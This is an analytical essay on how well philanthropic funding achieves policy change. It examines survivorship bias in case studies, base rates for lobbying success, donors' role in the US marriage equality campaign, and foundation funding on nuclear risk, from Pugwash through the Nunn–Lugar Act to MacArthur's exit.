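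Karnofsky's explanation was that others now fund more of the good work that foundations could do. US government spending on health rose from 0.26 percent of national income in 1902 to about 7 percent in 2009, leaving fewer obvious gaps for a foundation to fill. Alternatively, people may have forgotten the weaker projects of the 1920s but still remember those of the 1990s. The Casebook cannot settle which explanation is right because it contains no failures and no dissenting views. Karnofsky also thought the Casebook gave foundations credit too readily, for instance when it implied that the Rockefeller Foundation's studies of population had slowed population growth. Most of his favourites were in medical research and health care, so even the good cases provide little evidence about changing laws.

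Ditkoff and Grindle looked for patterns in 15 large successes for *Audacious Philanthropy*, a 2017 *Harvard Business Review* article based on research at the Bridgespan Group, a consultancy for nonprofits. The successes include tobacco control, same-sex marriage, polio eradication, infant car seats, an Indian chain of eye hospitals and *Sesame Street*. About 13 of the efforts (nearly 90 percent) took more than 20 years, and the median was about 45 years. About 12 (some 80 percent) needed a change in government funding, policy or action, about 11 (nearly 75 percent) involved active coordination across sectors, and about 10 (at least 66 percent) had one or more gifts of $10 million or more.

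Ditkoff and Grindle wrote that causality was "impossible to prove" and that luck and timing matter, but they still thought donors who followed the methods of these 15 efforts might substantially raise their odds of success. Their cases cannot support that claim, because they chose only efforts that had succeeded.

Suppose ten of 100 campaigns win, and nine of those ten had a donor who stayed for many years. Anyone who reads only about the winners will conclude that patient funding wins campaigns. To check this, they would need to know how many of the 90 losing campaigns also had patient funding, but nobody has written about those campaigns.

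| Losers with patient funding (of 90) | Win rate with patient funding | Win rate without it |
|---|---|---|
| 41 | 9 of 50, or 18% | 1 of 50, or 2% |
| 81 | 9 of 90, or 10% | 1 of 10, or 10% |
| 88 | 9 of 97, or 9% | 1 of 3, or 33% |

The same ten winners are consistent with patience multiplying the odds of success by nine, making no difference, or being associated with losing. If 81 of the losers also had patient donors, patience was simply common among winners and losers alike. Long campaigns may be similarly common in Washington. Lobbying had begun before the first study period on 67 of the 98 issues that Baumgartner and colleagues examined, and it continued afterwards on 87. Farm groups that wanted to sell more food to Cuba brought their bill back in every Congress from 2001, but it never came close to passing.

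Large gifts are a slightly better clue to why campaigns succeed than long duration. Ditkoff and Grindle report that only a small fraction of gifts for social change are large enough to have a noticeable effect, so finding $10 million gifts in two thirds of the successes is more surprising than finding long campaigns. But a campaign that lasts 45 years has many chances to receive a large gift, and donors like to join a cause that is already winning.

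Studying only successful policy changes can also hide an opponent's strength. In the Sunlight Foundation's *Who has a say in Washington* (2014), a researcher who had compiled historians' accounts of policymaking pointed out that the data covered only successful changes. Business groups more often try to stop a change than to make one, so such data leave out the changes they blocked.

### Choosing a base rate

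The obvious remedy would be a study that tracks all the policy grants of many foundations, including the forgotten ones. Karnofsky looked for one in 2013 and asked Baumgartner and two other scholars, Mark Schmitt and Steven Teles, whether it existed. He found case studies but no estimate of the overall return, and thought a good answer "could require an enormous, long-term effort". The later work by Pfaff and colleagues and the *Informational Lobbying* review don't provide a return on grants either, because they cover lobbying in general.

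He was nevertheless fairly optimistic, because his rough impression was that money went further in policy than elsewhere. Americans spent about $3 billion a year on lobbying, against roughly $30 billion a year of global health aid. A donor giving $1 billion a year would outspend the 18 largest US think tanks combined. A foundation may therefore be able to become a major spender on policy for relatively little money, but Baumgartner and colleagues found that the side with more resources won about half the time.

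For now, funders have to estimate a policy campaign's chance of success from lobbying success rates. The most useful adjustment they can make from Baumgartner and colleagues' data is for the presidential administration's position on the policy.

| Position of the administration | Significant change within two years | Within four years |
|---|---|---|
| All 98 issues | 17% | 28% |
| Pushing for change | 7 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
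| Defending the existing policy | 1 of 18 | 3 of 18 |

For an ambitious federal law that already has organised supporters, a reasonable starting estimate of the chance of success is one in five over four years. This is slightly below the overall rate of 28 percent because some of the changes counted in that rate were not the ones a given campaign wanted. If the administration opposes the law, one in ten is more reasonable. The observed rate in such cases is three in 18, but one of the three came about because a new president reversed the previous one's position, and the sample is so small that the true rate could be anywhere from about 4 to 41 percent. For a proposal with a sponsor but no organised supporters, the rate for bills is a better estimate.

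A funder should then adjust the starting figure for what has changed since 2002. Congress has passed an average of 455 laws per term since 1981, and the last full Congress passed about 60 percent of that. Cutting the figure in proportion would lower it from one in five to about one in eight, though this may be too large a cut if more policy now passes as part of large bills. An approaching change of government or a longer time horizon is a reason to raise the figure. This evidence does not support raising it for issues that get more public attention, because policy changed about as often on obscure issues as on prominent ones.

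A base rate does not show how much a grant raises the chance of success. The best available guide is the 15-point difference in success rates between poorly and well-supplied challengers, and one grant would add only part of that. Suppose a $10 million grant adds a tenth of it, or 1.5 points, to the chance of passing a law worth $1 billion. The expected benefit is $15 million, so the grant looks worthwhile.

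But the difference had disappeared after four years, so money may mostly have sped up changes that would have happened anyway. If the law's $1 billion of benefits is spread evenly over 20 years, passing it two years sooner is worth $100 million, and the same 1.5 points are worth $1.5 million.

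## Marriage equality in the United States

A funder applying these base rates to same-sex marriage in 2001 would have thought its chances very poor. No state allowed it, about 30 had passed laws refusing to recognise it, and in 1999 only 35 percent of Americans supported it. In 2015, the Supreme Court ruled in Obergefell v. Hodges that the Constitution gives same-sex couples the right to marry. The Bridgespan Group counted the campaign among 15 successes, so the case cannot show how often such bets succeed. The campaign's defeats are more instructive, because after each one the funders had to decide whether to keep funding it.

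*Philanthropy's Role in The Fight for Marriage Equality* (Soskis 2018) gives the most careful account of what donors contributed. Soskis wrote it for Open Philanthropy using books, journalism and the campaigners' own histories, without interviewing anyone. Bailey, Collins and colleagues (2024) cover much of the same period in *Legal entrepreneurship and the evolution of multidimensional advocacy in social movements*, which examines how Evan Wolfson, the lawyer who led the campaign, got other activists to put marriage first. They used process tracing, which tests a causal claim about one case by checking whether each step it implies left evidence. Some of their evidence came from interviews with Wolfson and his colleagues, so both accounts rely partly on the campaigners' own versions of events and are less independent than they look.

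### A campaign that other funders declined

In 1990 marriage was not a priority for gay-rights groups. AIDS and discrimination seemed more urgent, and some activists rejected marriage as a patriarchal institution. Their lawyers had also been wary of the federal courts since 1986, when the Supreme Court upheld Georgia's sodomy law. When three same-sex couples in Hawaii wanted to sue for marriage licences, both the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Lambda Legal, a gay-rights legal organisation, turned them down. Wolfson, who worked at Lambda, objected so strongly that the organisation briefly fired him. The couples hired a local lawyer at half his usual rate and paid him with small local donations.

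In 1993 Hawaii's Supreme Court ruled that the state's ban on same-sex marriage was sex discrimination and that the state would need a compelling reason to keep it. Lawyers who had dismissed the idea now took it seriously, and Lambda set up a marriage project under Wolfson. Soskis points out that philanthropists had given almost no direct funding for this change. The ruling also alarmed opponents. Congress passed the Defense of Marriage Act in 1996, which denied federal recognition to same-sex marriages, and in 1998 Hawaii's voters ended the case by amending the state constitution.

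Two years later the Evelyn and Walter Haas, Jr. Fund, a San Francisco family foundation that had recently taken up gay rights, discussed with Wolfson how it could help. He proposed a national organisation that would work only on marriage. According to Inside Philanthropy's *Here's One Funder Taking a Bow on Marriage Equality*, Robert Haas later recalled that many gay-rights advocates had told the foundation this was the wrong approach, and that the foundation itself had expected the struggle to take decades.

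The Haas, Jr. Fund first offered $10 million over four or five years if other donors would match it, but none did. It gave $2.5 million instead, which Wolfson used to start Freedom to Marry. In *Philanthropy's Role in the Marriage Win*, Wolfson recalls that foundations thought marriage too risky. Ford and Rockefeller had already refused to support an ACLU project on the subject in the 1980s, according to Philanthropy Daily's summary of Sasha Issenberg's history of the movement.

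Soskis still wanted to confirm these figures when he wrote. The foundation's records agree on the $2.5 million but not on the date. An earlier timeline reprinted in SSIR's *Path to Equality* puts the grant in May 2001, while the Haas, Jr. Fund's *Marriage Equality Timeline* lists it under 2002 as a five-year commitment, or about $500,000 a year.

The failed match was a blow to Wolfson, but it is the best evidence that the grant had counterfactual impact. If other foundations had been waiting to pay for a national marriage campaign, an offer of $10 million should have persuaded at least one of them to contribute. Wolfson might have started something without the grant, but Soskis thinks it would have been considerably less effective.

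### Holding on through the defeats

Until 2009 Freedom to Marry operated on $1.2 million to $1.5 million a year with about five staff. It planned to win over individual states, build public support, and go to Congress or the Supreme Court only when enough states had changed. It also gave about a quarter of its revenue to other gay-rights groups, more than $15 million by 2015. Bailey and colleagues think this mattered because those groups had feared it would compete with them for donors.

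A lawsuit by a Boston legal group, Gay and Lesbian Advocates and Defenders (GLAD), made Massachusetts the first state with same-sex marriage in 2004. Campaigners there had relied on volunteers and on what one of them called "take this and go away" money. Once the campaigners had a court victory to defend, donors including Tim Gill, founder of the software company Quark, made large gifts. Soskis noticed the same pattern elsewhere. Donors were drawn to a fight, but people with little funding had usually done the work that made it possible.

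In March 2004, several foundations, including Gill, Haas, Ford and Open Society, formed the Civil Marriage Collaborative. It was a funder collaborative, a group of donors who pool money or agree on a common strategy, and it gave $935,000 to groups in ten states in its first year. That November, voters in 11 states approved bans on same-sex marriage. Some Democrats blamed the marriage issue for their loss of the presidential election, and some leading gay-rights groups wanted to retreat from it, but the funders continued their support.

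In February 2005 the Gill Foundation brought the leaders of the main groups to Denver. One of its officials, a veteran AIDS activist, reportedly told them that nobody would leave the room without a plan. By June a working group had written one, known as 10-10-10-20, which every major group signed. It aimed for marriage in ten states, civil unions in ten, a weaker form of legal recognition in ten more, and a shift in public opinion in the other 20. The campaign would begin in the courts of states where it was most likely to win and where voters would find it hardest to overturn the result.

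How much the funders contributed to this is hard to judge. Matt Coles of the ACLU drafted the plan, and Bailey and colleagues think it owed a great deal to a "Blueprint" that Wolfson had published in 2001. Accounts differ on whether activists or Gill asked for the meeting. The funders seem to have done more to help the groups agree than to supply ideas. Soskis thinks that without the funders, the groups would have united later and more loosely, and some would have been more likely to back out.

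The worst defeat came in California. The state's Supreme Court allowed same-sex marriage in May 2008, and 18,000 couples married before 52 percent of voters approved Proposition 8, which banned it again. Opponents of the ban raised more than $44 million and supporters more than $39 million, so the opponents didn't lose for lack of money overall. But much of their money came after a late appeal. Wolfson argues that they lost because donors had not paid for enough persuasion before the measure reached the ballot.

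Limited evidence suggested that earlier persuasion could work. In one California county, campaigners had tested an advertisement that encouraged empathy with gay couples. Support for same-sex marriage rose 11 points there in a week, while it stayed flat in a comparison county. The test county was later the only one in Southern California to reject Proposition 8. The result is striking, but it comes from one pair of counties.

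In 2009, Maine's voters repealed the state's same-sex marriage law by 53 percent to 47, and New York's Senate rejected a similar bill. The funders kept giving but changed how they worked. The Collaborative halved the number of states it supported and required polling and a plan from applicants before funding them. Freedom to Marry grew to about 40 staff and added a 501(c)(4) arm. In each state, charitable money paid for public education well before a vote, and 501(c)(4) groups took over as the vote approached.

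The funders also paid for research into why they kept losing. Freedom to Marry's staff reviewed 85 sets of data from earlier campaigns, and researchers tested new messages in Oregon. They concluded that arguments about legal rights and benefits were not changing minds. Straight people thought of their own marriages in terms of love and commitment, and a list of benefits made them think gay couples wanted something else. The new advertisements talked about commitment, and often featured relatives of gay people explaining how they had changed their minds. HuffPost's *The Marriage Movement's Secret Weapon* describes how the researchers gave state campaigns all their material, including drafts and raw poll tables, to adapt locally. *Freedom to Marry Reboots* (2011), in the gay and lesbian magazine The Advocate, reports that Wolfson hoped to raise national support from 52 percent to as much as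 58 percent in three years.

New York legalized same-sex marriage in 2011, after Gill and his allies had helped unseat three senators who voted against the earlier bill. The movement had lost almost every statewide vote for a decade and a half, but in November 2012 voters in Maine, Maryland, Minnesota and Washington sided with same-sex couples. The four campaigns raised about $42 million, and their opponents about $11 million. In June 2013 the Supreme Court struck down the central part of the Defense of Marriage Act in United States v. Windsor. Lower courts then overturned one state ban after another, and 37 states had same-sex marriage when the justices heard Obergefell.

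### How much donors spent

The published totals range from $20 million to more than $300 million, mostly because they count different things. Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors' *Civil Marriage Collaborative* (2018) gives figures for both the pooled fund and the partners' wider spending.

| Total | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Over $20 million | Money the Collaborative's members pooled for joint grants | Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors |
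| $39 million | The Haas, Jr. Fund's own spending on marriage, 2001–2015 | Haas, Jr. Fund |
| Nearly $60 million | Everything Freedom to Marry raised, 2001–2015 | Soskis |
| $120 million | Philanthropic money for the marriage campaign as a whole | Wolfson |
| $153 million | All marriage spending by the Collaborative's partners | Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors |
| Over $300 million | The Gill Foundation's giving towards marriage equality | Soskis |

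These figures overlap, so adding them would count some dollars several times. For example, a Haas grant to Freedom to Marry counts toward the foundation's total, Freedom to Marry's total and the partners' $153 million.

Gill was one of the Collaborative's partners and could not have spent twice what all of them spent together, so the $300 million Gill figure probably includes other gay-rights work. The Haas, Jr. Fund's total also depends on what is counted. The fund's *LGBT Equality* gives $39 million for marriage alone, more than $60 million with work against discrimination, and over $105 million for all its LGBT grants across 21 years.

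The most reasonable estimate of funding for marriage alone is $120 million to $153 million. That range probably excludes most of the money for ballot campaigns, since private foundations can't earmark grants for them. About $86 million of the ballot money went to the fight over Proposition 8 and the four votes of 2012. Nobody has counted general support for groups such as Lambda Legal and the ACLU, which did much of the legal work.

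### How much difference the money made

Public support was rising before most of the money arrived. In Gallup's polls, it rose from 27 percent in 1996 to a little over 40 percent in 2010, or about one point a year. In August 2010, a national poll found a majority in favour for the first time, before campaigners had used the new messages widely. Freedom to Marry raised more than three quarters of its money from 2011 onwards, and by 2011 the country was already about evenly divided.

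If support for same-sex marriage had grown by one percentage point a year, it would have been in the high forties by 2015, but it was above 60 percent. The campaign may explain some of that difference of about 13 points, but in the same years President Obama endorsed same-sex marriage, more gay people came out to their families, and the court rulings themselves may have changed minds. According to the campaign's own polling, at least half of the total shift came from people changing their minds rather than from younger voters replacing older ones. People most often said they changed their minds because they had come to know a gay person. Gill, who probably spent more on the cause than anyone, also thought that people coming out was by far the most important force.

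The best local evidence is from Maine. Support there rose from 47 percent in November 2009 to 53 percent in June 2011, a period when charitable money paid for all the campaigning, and stayed at about that level until the 2012 vote. The Collaborative commissioned this evaluation of its own grants, and the evaluator warned that she could not separate their effect from that of other changes. A randomised field experiment on persuasion could have separated them.

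According to the same evaluation, nearly $1.5 million of public education in Washington State raised support by one to three points. Even if everyone it persuaded had previously opposed the measure, the margin would have moved by at most six points, less than the measure's winning margin of more than seven.

Obama's endorsement in May 2012 seems to have had a larger effect than any advertisement. Polls showed support among black voters rising by as much as ten points almost at once, which may have decided the close vote in Maryland. Donors had some part in the endorsement too. Vice President Biden announced his own support first, shortly after a campaigner had questioned him at an event, and this forced Obama to address the issue. Wolfson advised the White House on how Obama should explain his change of mind.

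The Supreme Court was the last step from funding to marriage equality. Justice Kennedy wrote the 5–4 majority opinions in both Windsor and Obergefell. In Windsor he referred to the states that had recently allowed same-sex marriage, and in Obergefell he cited years of campaigns and court cases to show that the country had already debated the question. This supports the donors' claim that state victories mattered. Nathaniel Frank, whose history of the movement Soskis relies on most, notes that same-sex marriage was not much more popular than gun control, which had made far less progress. Although the comparison is loose, since a court can strike down a marriage ban but cannot write a gun law, it is a reason to doubt that public opinion would have produced the same result without organised campaigns and lawsuits.

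Soskis concludes that the movement would probably not have won so much so quickly without donors, but that it is harder to say whether it would have won eventually. The case that the money mattered is strongest for the early years, when nobody else would fund the work. By 2014 Freedom to Marry was raising $12.2 million a year. The Haas, Jr. Fund's list of its grants, *Freedom to Marry*, records $375,000 for that year, about 3 percent of the total, and other donors could easily have replaced that amount.

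The choice of marriage also had a downside. Bailey and colleagues argue that the Haas grant and the Collaborative's money helped crowd out other concerns, such as discrimination in housing and jobs and violence against transgender people. Wolfson answers that most of the money was new and that the movement as a whole ended up with more. Both may be right. In 2014 a Haas official warned that employers in 29 states could fire someone for being gay, and the Supreme Court did not end that until 2020.

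### Where the insiders were right and wrong

Soskis uses "insiders" for the movement's established national groups, which received most of the funding, and "outsiders" for people who had less access to that money and were more willing to take risks. The terms refer to their position in the movement, not their tactics. Insiders thought several of the outsiders' decisive moves were reckless.

| Outsiders' move | Insiders' response | What followed |
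|---|---|---|
| Hawaii couples seek to sue, 1990 | ACLU and Lambda decline the case | A court victory in 1993, then a federal law and about 30 state laws against same-sex marriage |
| San Francisco's mayor issues licences, 2004 | The move disrupts their gradual strategy | Thousands of weddings, a fall in public support, and 11 state bans that November |
| Edie Windsor seeks help to challenge the Defense of Marriage Act, 2009 | Leading groups tell her it is the wrong time | The Supreme Court strikes down the Act's central part in 2013 |
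| Federal suit against Proposition 8, 2009 | Nine groups publish a letter opposing federal lawsuits | Marriages resume in California in 2013, without a national ruling |

Donors disagreed about the last suit. Chad Griffin, a political consultant, set up the American Foundation for Equal Rights to pay for it and hired the two lawyers who had opposed each other in Bush v. Gore. Gill denounced the idea at a fundraising event for his donor network. Griffin raised the money in Hollywood instead, starting with $3 million to $5 million from a few rich supporters. Once he had filed the suit, the established groups helped, since opposing it would have achieved nothing.

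Either side could claim it had been right. The suit restored marriage in the largest state, and the trial showed how little evidence supported the ban. But the insiders had said that the Supreme Court was not ready for a national ruling, and in 2013 it avoided giving one. Windsor had asked only that the federal government recognise marriages already legal in some states, and insiders had spent years winning marriage rights in those states. One of her lawyers, though, thought the Court might have ruled less broadly for her if it had not been hearing the more ambitious case at the same time.

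The insiders' caution therefore looks wrong mainly in hindsight. A single vote the other way in 2013 would have brought the kind of defeat they feared, and Griffin's backers could easily have been wrong to fund a suit that other funders had rejected. But if Gill and the Collaborative had controlled all the money, the California suit might never have gone ahead.

Insiders also misjudged their own side. Freedom to Marry gave no money to the 2012 Maryland campaign because the state fell short of the group's benchmarks. Another national group stepped in, and voters there approved marriage equality. But the insiders' message research seems to have been one of the best investments anyone made.

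Opponents responded forcefully to early victories, but it is less clear that the public did. Bishin, Hayes and colleagues (2016), in *Opinion Backlash and Public Attitudes*, tested whether gains for gay rights turn people against them. They surveyed more than 2,400 people in June 2013, just before the Supreme Court's rulings (UCI News, *Political science study co-authored by UCI debunks idea of public opinion backlash*), and found no such effect, even among evangelicals (Bishin 2016, *Granting gay rights does not lead to public opinion backlash*). By then same-sex marriage had majority support, so the result may not hold for 2004, when support fell after the San Francisco weddings. Legislators and organised opponents can also pass bans without any change in opinion, and a constitutional ban is hard to remove. The insiders' own lawsuit in Massachusetts helped provoke the bans of 2004, so leaving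 the outsiders unfunded would not have prevented them.

The lawsuits looked more reckless at some times than at others. In 2006 the political scientist Gerald Rosenberg argued that the movement would have been better off if its lawyers had never sued, or had lost. By the end of that year 24 states had constitutional bans on same-sex marriage and one state allowed it, so a funder evaluating its grants then might well have agreed with him. Bailey and colleagues object that Rosenberg treated the lawyers as naive believers in the courts, when they had been combining lawsuits with lobbying and public education all along.

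### What was unusual about the campaign

Karnofsky (2018), in *History of Philanthropy Case Study*, doubted that the same methods would work for a cause without a similar cultural trend behind it. Three other advantages would also be hard to copy.

Several of the biggest donors were gay or had gay children, which gave them a personal reason to keep funding the campaign after a defeat. When the New York bill failed in 2009, Gill replied to the campaign's leader, "That's sad. What's next?" A professional grantmaker who answered to a board might have found it harder to continue after that loss. Few groups that face discrimination include people who can spend hundreds of millions of dollars to end it.

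Republican families had gay members too, and the campaign for marriage equality drew Republican donors. Five of the 25 donors who gave Freedom to Marry more than $100,000 were Republicans, and they gave a total of almost $5 million. The Advocate's *Freedom to Marry Pours $3 Million into State Marriage Battles* (2012) reports that Republican donors supplied more than a third of a $3 million fund for three of that year's ballot campaigns. One of them, the hedge fund manager Paul Singer, had also recruited other Wall Street donors to support New York's law. A former chairman of the Republican National Committee helped win over Republican legislators there.

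The campaign could also win one state at a time. A defeat affected only that state, and campaigners could study it before trying elsewhere or going back. Maine's voters rejected same-sex marriage in 2009 and approved it in 2012, after the funders had spent the intervening years finding out what had gone wrong.

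## Nuclear risk from Pugwash to MacArthur's exit

Nine governments own nuclear weapons, and a treaty needs at least two of them to agree, so campaigners cannot work state by state, as the marriage campaign did. Donors also have little to measure, because they are trying to prevent a war that has not happened. Funders of work on the worst risks from AI have the same difficulty, so the nuclear record is their closest precedent.

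### What donors bought at Pugwash

The Pugwash conferences began in 1957, when 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War met privately in a Nova Scotia village to discuss nuclear disarmament. The organisers had written to rich people in several countries asking for money and received small gifts or refusals. Two businessmen, Aristotle Onassis and Cyrus Eaton, then offered to pay, but each wanted to choose the place. The scientists accepted Eaton's offer and met in Pugwash, where he had a country lodge.

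The historian Paul Rubinson reviewed the research on these conferences for Open Philanthropy's history project, and Karnofsky (2019) quotes him at length in *History of Philanthropy Literature Review*. The money paid for meetings, staff and travel, since most scientists could not afford to go abroad. For years there was not enough for a central office. In 1963 the American group thought it needed $50,000 a year (about $410,000 in 2019 prices), and in most years it had about half that. The Ford Foundation later helped, at one point with about $20,000 a year.

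Eaton was a difficult donor. He was friendly with Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, accepted the Lenin Peace Prize in 1960 and wanted to speak at the conferences. Anticommunists used him to attack the group. The scientists eventually gave up his money and had trouble replacing it. Physicist Joseph Rotblat, who shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with Pugwash, recalled that the group ran "on a shoestring" for many years, according to the forum entry *Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*.

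Rubinson's review links Pugwash most closely with the 1963 treaty banning all but underground nuclear tests and the 1972 treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles. For both, it cites people closely involved in the negotiations who credited the conferences. Mikhail Gorbachev also told Rotblat that Pugwash scientists had been crucial in shaping his opposition to nuclear weapons, and two of his foreign policy advisers had attended Pugwash conferences.

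Karnofsky found this a fairly strong case for influence, though he noted that a literature review cannot test it in detail. Most of the evidence is testimony, and a statesman talking to a peace campaigner has reason to be generous with credit. The case study *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile* examines the 1972 treaty more closely. Its author thinks the talks, if they had any effect, made Soviet negotiators more willing to propose wide limits, but does not think the final outcome depended on the talks. Christiansen and Simonen (2025), in a book about Pugwash, call its impact on world politics "modest".

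Even a modest effect would have been a bargain at that price. Karnofsky doubted that funders could find many such bargains now, because he could hardly imagine that an influential series of conferences between top scientists would struggle to raise $500,000 a year.

Pugwash's effect on later funders is easier to trace. *University-Government-Foundation Collaboration on Arms Control and Security Policy in the United States* (Evangelista, 2025) describes two people who attended the first meeting. Paul Doty, a Harvard chemist, told McGeorge Bundy, who ran the Ford Foundation, that he worried his generation of arms control experts would have no successors, and in 1973 Ford set aside $4.5 million for university research on the subject. Harvard used $3 million of it to start a centre that trained more than 400 research fellows over the next 25 years. Ruth Adams, an editor, became the first director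 of the MacArthur Foundation's peace and security programme, which began in 1984, and helped give $133 million to 655 recipients in seven years.

### The Nunn–Lugar Act, step by step

By 1991 Doty's centre at Harvard had a new director, the physicist Ashton Carter, and two foundations, the Carnegie Corporation of New York and MacArthur, had been funding work like his for most of a decade. Carnegie started a programme on avoiding nuclear war in 1983 under its president, David Hamburg. The programme paid for research, meetings between American and Soviet experts, and events where scholars met members of Congress. MacArthur made seven grants to the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, between 1984 and 1989, the last worth $5 million over five years.

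Carter, William Perry of Stanford and John Steinbruner of Brookings used this money to develop an idea they called cooperative security. They argued that rival countries could make each other safer by helping to guard and reduce one another's weapons. Carnegie also paid for a Prevention of Proliferation Task Force through Brookings.

*Nunn-Lugar Report* (Soskis, 2013) compiles participants' and historians' accounts of what happened next. After a coup against Gorbachev failed in August 1991, it became clear that the Soviet Union might break up with some 27,000 nuclear weapons on its territory. Sam Nunn, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, met Gorbachev in Moscow soon afterwards and came home alarmed. He and Les Aspin, his counterpart in the House, proposed spending defence money on securing Soviet weapons and on humanitarian aid. The White House gave them little support,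 and many members of Congress objected to sending aid to Moscow. Nunn and Aspin withdrew the proposal on 13 November.

By then Carter's team had finished *Soviet Nuclear Fission*, a study of how control over the weapons could fail if the Soviet Union broke up. It recommended an American programme to help secure them.

On 19 November Hamburg brought Carter, Perry and Steinbruner to meet Nunn and Richard Lugar, a Republican senator who had also been following the problem. Carter presented the study, then stayed to draft a bill with three of the senators' staff. Two days later he repeated the briefing at a breakfast for about 16 senators. Nunn and Lugar published an article in the *Washington Post* the next day. On 25 November the Senate voted 86 to 8 to spend $500 million of the Pentagon's budget on controlling and destroying Soviet weapons. President Bush signed the act on 12 December, two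 weeks before the Soviet Union dissolved. According to Lugar, the programme had eliminated or deactivated 7,514 warheads and 32 nuclear submarines by the end of 2009.

### Records and recollections

In its own history of its nuclear grants, Carnegie Corporation of New York (2012) says the report "led to" the act. Some of the steps between the two are documented, while others depend on later accounts by people who were present.

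| Link | Evidence for it | What is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Foundations paid for the research | Grant records | How much the universities would have done without the grants |
| The study came before the bill | The study itself, published in 1991 | How much of it went into the bill |
| The earlier proposal failed | Its withdrawal by Nunn and Aspin | How many senators opposed it, since it never came to a vote |
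| The briefings changed senators' minds | Accounts by Nunn, Lugar, Carter and Perry | How much the Soviet visitors had already done |
| The Senate passed the act | A recorded vote of 86 to 8 | Only the date, which participants remember differently |

The fourth link matters most and has the weakest evidence. Nunn and Lugar called the change in the Senate the most abrupt they had ever seen there. Soskis treats the failure of the earlier proposal as something like an experimental control, because the foundations' experts were absent the first time and present the second. But by the second attempt, Nunn also had a Republican partner, and the new bill was narrower and looked less like foreign aid. Four Soviet visitors had also come to Washington between late October and mid-November to ask for help. One, the deputy minister for atomic energy, told a group of senators that his country lacked the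 money and buildings to store its weapons safely. In a 1999 article, Lugar himself suggested that Russian warnings had prompted the act.

Memories of these weeks are unreliable. Some participants place the first briefing in Nunn's office and others in Lugar's. Carter and Perry date the Senate vote to 28 November, which was Thanksgiving Day. In *Reflecting on the Origins and Successes of Our Nuclear Grantmaking* (Benedict, Platz and Schlater), Kennette Benedict, who ran MacArthur's programme at the time, recalls experts first raising the idea with the two senators at a gathering "around 1992", after the act had become law. Both foundations can show that they paid for the experts and the meetings, but neither can show from records that a meeting changed a vote.

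Hamburg said in interviews that both senators had served with him, Perry and Steinbruner on a steering committee on proliferation. If so, the senators already knew all three men before the briefing of 19 November, and the grants probably did more through years of acquaintance than through that one presentation. An official who had worked on the Harvard study similarly told the researcher Sara Kutchesfahani that Congress might have had nothing to put in its bill without the study, that the academics could not have made law without Nunn and Lugar, and that the two sides might never have connected without their earlier relationships.

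Without the Soviet collapse, *Soviet Nuclear Fission* would probably have achieved very little, since it was about a country breaking up. Congress had refused to help Moscow even after the coup, and it would have had even less reason to pay for dismantling a stable rival's weapons. The broader research might have informed ordinary arms control talks. An evaluator visiting Carnegie in July 1991 would have found eight years of grants and many well-attended meetings, but no legislation.

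Soskis thinks that Nunn might have passed a similar bill without the study, but almost certainly not as fast. A few months mattered far more here than they do for most laws, because Congress was about to leave for the year and the danger was greatest while four new countries were deciding who controlled the weapons. Speed may have been most of what the foundations paid for, and they kept paying for it afterwards. Carnegie funded a visit to Russia and Ukraine by the senators, Carter, Perry and Hamburg in March 1992, and Congress then widened the programme. Perry later became secretary of defence, and Carter ran the programme as an assistant secretary. *Foundations Can Play a Role in International Peace and Security* (American Diplomacy, 2010) describes the similar career of Gary Samore, who received and recommended foundation grants before he coordinated President Obama's summit on securing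 nuclear material.

The return on this spending depends on which grants the cost includes. The Harvard study alone was cheap, but nobody could have known in 1983 which study would matter, so a fairer estimate should also count the hundreds of other grants that kept the experts employed. Soskis did not find a total for those grants.

### MacArthur's Big Bet

The Cold War ended soon after, and foundations ended much of their funding. Ford turned to social justice and education at home. MacArthur stayed, spending $460 million on nuclear security over three decades, but by 2015 it wanted fewer, bolder programmes. It closed its broader peace and security work, as Inside Philanthropy's *Scary Stakes* describes, and made nuclear weapons one of four "Big Bets", each with an ambitious goal and a time limit.

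MacArthur wanted to end the production of highly enriched uranium and plutonium that could be used in weapons, and to eliminate existing stocks. Nobody can build a nuclear weapon without one of these materials. MacArthur expected its grants to produce good proposals and better contacts between governments, which would help stabilise the system of treaties and norms by 2025. Governments would then negotiate an agreement on the materials by 2030. Between October 2014 and June 2020, MacArthur made 228 grants to 88 organisations, worth $100.8 million.

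MacArthur based its plan on a political climate that lasted about a year. Its board approved the strategy in December 2015, after many countries had agreed to give up weapons-usable material. Donald Trump won the presidency in November 2016, and his administration withdrew from several nuclear agreements. In 2017 MacArthur moved more money into protecting the existing treaties, but it did not significantly change its methods or the results it expected.

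Gienapp, Chew and colleagues (2020) reviewed the programme for the consultancy ORS Impact in *2020 Evaluation & Learning Synthesis*, using data from May 2019 to June 2020. They found that grantees had produced credible proposals, reached congressional staff and officials, and kept talks between hostile governments going. When governments were ready to act, grantees also contributed to specific decisions, including the closure of a plutonium fuel plant in South Carolina and funding for research into running US Navy submarines on uranium unsuitable for bombs.

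But the treaty system was considerably weaker than when the programme began. Gienapp and colleagues saw no "clear line of sight" to a stable system by 2025 unless conditions improved and MacArthur changed its strategy. They also saw none to an agreement by 2030. They could not tell whether the cause was the hostile political climate, gaps in the plan's logic or their own data. They thought outside groups can do little beyond advising and making room for dialogue, especially when governments do not want to act.

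### Why the foundation left

MacArthur decided at the end of 2020 to stop all its nuclear grantmaking. It set aside about $30 million for final "capstone" grants and made its last payments at the end of 2023. In Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding*, Valerie Chang, the managing director in charge, attributed the decision to the missing line of sight, which she said several sources of data had confirmed. She also praised the grantees' "deep and critical impact" and hoped other funders would give the field the attention it deserved.

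Joan Rohlfing, the president of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, called the exit "a big blow" and thought it was the moment to invest more. Her organisation, which Nunn co-founded in 2001, had been one of MacArthur's largest grantees, so she had an interest in the outcome. By her account, MacArthur had a new president who was reviewing its priorities, its lead nuclear officer had left, and by mid-2020 nobody senior there was arguing for the subject. She said the evaluation had found a flaw in one strategy, and instead of replacing that strategy, MacArthur left the field without explaining why. She also blamed nuclear experts, herself included, for failing to show the public and funders why the issue mattered.

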